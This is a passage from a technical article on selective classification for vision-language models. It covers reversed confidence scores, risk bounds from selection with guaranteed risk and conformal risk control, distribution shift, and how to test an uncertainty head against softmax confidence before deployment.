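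The model's accuracy also limits coverage. If a model has accuracy a, no score can achieve a risk of r at coverage above a/(1 − r). For a risk of 10%, the limit is 78% coverage in this example, but only 40% for CLIP on EuroSAT, where its accuracy is 35.8%.

### Why a reversed score is worse than none

Without a score, the system could answer everything with an error rate of 30%. Using the reversed score to withhold half the answers raises the error rate on the rest to 38%. It also makes human review less effective, because checking the 5,000 withheld answers finds 1,100 errors, whereas checking a random half would find about 1,500.

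Flipping the score would keep the half that was withheld, which is 78% correct, but this is unsafe if the sign of the correlation can change. Ju and colleagues found that it changed between datasets and between training seeds. On a dataset where the original score has the right sign, the flipped score would keep the half that is 62% correct. If half the heads have each sign, fixing the direction in advance gives 62% or 78% accuracy with equal chance, which averages to 70%, the same as withholding at random.

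### Setting a threshold on labelled data

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), starts with a trained classifier, any confidence score and m labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on. The user chooses a target risk, such as 10%, and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. SGR sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the n examples above the threshold and the k errors among them, then solves this equation for b:

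$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}$$

The solution b is an upper bound on the true error rate, because a sample with k or fewer errors would be very unlikely if the rate were that high. When b is below the target, SGR lowers the confidence threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, it raises it. The search takes about log₂ m steps, and SGR divides δ by the number of steps to allow for the chance that the sample has unusually few errors at any of them.

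With 1,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the search has ten steps and the right-hand side is 0.005. If 50 of the 500 accepted examples are wrong, the observed risk is 10%, but the bound is about 14%. More labelled examples bring the bound closer to the observed risk.

On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv set thresholds for softmax confidence with about 25,000 labelled images and δ = 0.001. For a target error rate of 5%, VGG-16 classified 43% of new images, and the more accurate ResNet-50 classified 49%. For a target of 10%, they classified 60% and 65%. The error rate on these images stayed below the bound every time.

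The guarantee holds for any score, but it doesn't ensure useful coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn in a footnote that the bound can be far from the target if the score is badly skewed. The unrelated score in the table has an error rate of 30% at every threshold. To certify a risk of 10% with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ = 0.005 and no errors, SGR would need the 51 most certain examples all to be right. The chance of that is about one in 80 million, so in practice SGR would fail to reach the target.

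Their comparison of softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout shows how much the choice of score can matter. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, VGG-16 had an error rate of 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores gave nearly identical results. The dropout score was the variance of the predicted class's output, so unlike the spread of an image embedding, it depended on the model's answer.

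### What conformal risk control promises

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, also sets a threshold from labelled data. For n examples with an average loss of R̂(λ) at threshold λ and a maximum loss of B, it picks the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat R(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. This guarantee is an average over possible labelled samples, so the risk can exceed α for an unlucky sample. SGR instead limits how often this happens.

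The proof requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any example. Selective risk violates this condition because withholding a correct answer raises the error rate among the remaining answers. With a reversed score, stricter thresholds increase the risk on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum when the condition fails.

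A developer could avoid the problem by limiting the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer, since withholding more answers never raises that share. But a useless score can easily meet such a limit. In the 10,000-prediction example, random withholding meets a 10% limit by answering only a third of the inputs. About 1,000 of those 3,333 answers are wrong, so a user who receives an answer still faces a 30% chance of error.

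*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk itself. The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the labelled examples meet the target. The guarantee includes an allowance, β, for how much the result can change when one example is left out of the calibration set. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images, softmax confidence and a target accuracy of 90%, β was 0.006. Accuracy was just under 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with one.

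The paper's formula subtracts β directly from the guaranteed accuracy. However, its loss function counts withheld inputs too, so the allowance should be divided by coverage:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}) \le \alpha + \frac{\beta}{\phi}$$

With β = 0.006, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points at 50% coverage and 6 points at 10% coverage.

β can be small even when a score doesn't predict errors. In one of Angelopoulos's illustrations, the error rate is 35% at every confidence level and the target is 25%. The running error rate stays well above the target, so leaving out one example hardly moves the threshold, but only because the method withholds nearly everything.

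### When the data changes

Both kinds of guarantee assume that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. A threshold set on ordinary photographs therefore has no guarantee for drawings or pictures from a different camera. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points out that a guarantee against arbitrary changes must either rest on further assumptions or let the system withhold answers. It treats withholding as the way around this limit, but the system still has to recognise which inputs it should not answer.

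Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a correction for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the right label for each input does not. It gives more weight to labelled examples of the kinds that have become more common. Developers must know these weights or estimate them from unlabelled data in the new setting, and the loss must still never rise as the threshold gets stricter. For other changes, the 2022 paper gives only a bound that adds up the distances between the new distribution and that of each labelled example. With 1,000 examples and a maximum loss of 1, a distance of 0.001 per example, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to make the bound useless.

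Experiments confirm that the ranking itself can get worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested selective classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. As the images differed more from the training data, accuracy fell further below what a perfect score would achieve at the same coverage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that reports the same experiments, explains that withholding predictions no longer isolated the easy inputs. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not close the gap.

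*VX-One* (2026) tested network security classifiers on types of attack that were missing from their training data. For five of the seven types in one dataset, the median top probability was at least 0.999. A fixed confidence threshold withheld almost nothing, and a stricter one would not have helped, because the confidence values no longer contained the information needed to decide which predictions to withhold. These were not vision-language models, but a head that gives low uncertainty to unfamiliar images would have the same problem.

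### Testing a head before use

A developer should start with labelled images from the intended setting and the list of classes the system will use, since a different list can reverse the correlation. The images should be divided into three sets, one for choosing a score and its direction, one for setting the threshold, and one for the final check. Using the same images throughout would make the result look better than it is, because the score that performs best on those images does so partly by chance.

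A weaker relation takes more labelled images to detect. In the earlier example, the model's error rate under the weak score is 28% in the more certain half of the images and 32% in the less certain half. Under the reversed score, the rates are 38% and 22%. The difference between halves equals two standard errors at about 2,100 labelled images for the weak score, but at only about 130 for the reversed one. A small test can therefore catch a serious reversal, even if it is too small to show that a weak score is useful.

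The test needs two baselines on the same predictions. Random withholding requires no experiment, because its expected accuracy equals the accuracy before withholding. Softmax confidence is harder to beat, and developers should measure it on their own data. Across the 13 datasets in *ViLU*, its AUROC for detecting CLIP's errors ranged from 64.1 on EuroSAT to 89.9 on CIFAR-10. Low accuracy does not reliably predict poor error detection, although the paper connects the two. On a dataset of aircraft models, CLIP was right 18.1% of the time, yet softmax confidence had an AUROC of 75.7.

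Softmax confidence takes almost no extra computation, so a developer needs to know whether the head adds to it. They can test this by combining the two scores on the first set of images and checking whether the combination gives a lower risk on the third. With enough labels, a trained error predictor is another useful comparison. One such predictor, ViLU, beat softmax confidence using about 2.5% of ImageNet's training images.

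The developer should compare the scores by AUROC and by the whole risk-coverage curve. If the application can tolerate a 5% error rate, the curve shows how many questions the system can answer using each score. Accuracy at 90% rejection is not enough by itself, because few systems are useful if they withhold nine out of ten answers.

Developers should also train several heads with different seeds and test each one separately. Good results from four heads do not show that a fifth will work, so the head they deploy must be one that passed the test. They should also test with the encoder they will use, because results from one encoder may not carry over to another. When Lin and colleagues varied the threshold for their method, ICPE, error detection was most stable at 0.4 to 0.6 on CLIP and 0.1 to 0.4 on SigLIP. They recommend 0.4 for both, which is at the edge of each range. They chose it by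 F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms, so it doesn't guarantee any particular risk.

Finally, the overall risk can be low even when the risk for one group is high. Suppose the strong score's 500 errors consist of 300 among 4,500 answers about everyday objects and 200 among 500 answers about objects from one region. The overall risk is 10%, but it is 6.7% for the first group and 40% for the second. Coverage can also differ between groups, especially with density scores, which can assign high uncertainty to rare inputs even when the model answers them correctly. Ju and colleagues recommend testing each subgroup or having people review the uncertain cases when safety or fairness is at stake.

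A head that doesn't improve on softmax confidence at the required coverage isn't useful for deciding which answers to withhold. If it does better, the developer should keep labelling a random sample of new inputs, including some the system answered, because checking only the withheld answers would miss confident mistakes.

### Uses that do not require a correlation with error

A score can help detect unfamiliar inputs even if it doesn't predict errors on familiar ones. For example, it could alert a developer that a camera has changed before anyone knows whether accuracy has suffered. The right test for this use is whether the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Ju and colleagues ran this test for REPVLM on CLIP, with ImageNet as the familiar data and artistic images from ImageNet-R and satellite images from EuroSAT as the unfamiliar data. They report that REPVLM detected the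 unfamiliar images well.

But unfamiliar images aren't always harder to classify. For the SigLIP model in the same paper, the rejection results imply an accuracy above 87.7% on ImageNet-R but at most 80.2% on ImageNet. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes the task easier. A system that withheld its answers on all artistic images would discard answers that are right more often than the ones it gives on ordinary photographs.

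The difference between the two tasks also appears in the mathematics. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) bases selective classification on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to decide between two hypotheses. Applied to right and wrong predictions, it gives the confidence score

$$s(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{right})}{p(x \mid \text{wrong})}$$

A density score such as REPVLM's instead estimates how common an input is overall. The score can be high for a kind of image that is common among both right and wrong predictions, such as the dogs of similar breeds in the earlier example. Density is a natural measure of unfamiliarity, but detecting errors depends on the ratio.

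An uncertainty score can also help choose examples to label, even if it doesn't correlate with the model's current errors. A model might classify unusual teapots correctly most of the time and still learn more from labels for them than from labels for additional ordinary photographs. Researchers can test this use by training one model on examples chosen with the score and another on the same number of random examples, then comparing their accuracy, as Baumann and colleagues did for BayesVLM.

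Cleaning a training dataset needs a similar test. Ju and colleagues propose using REPVLM to clean datasets, but they do not report training a model on the cleaned data, so it is unclear whether removing every example above a threshold would improve a model.
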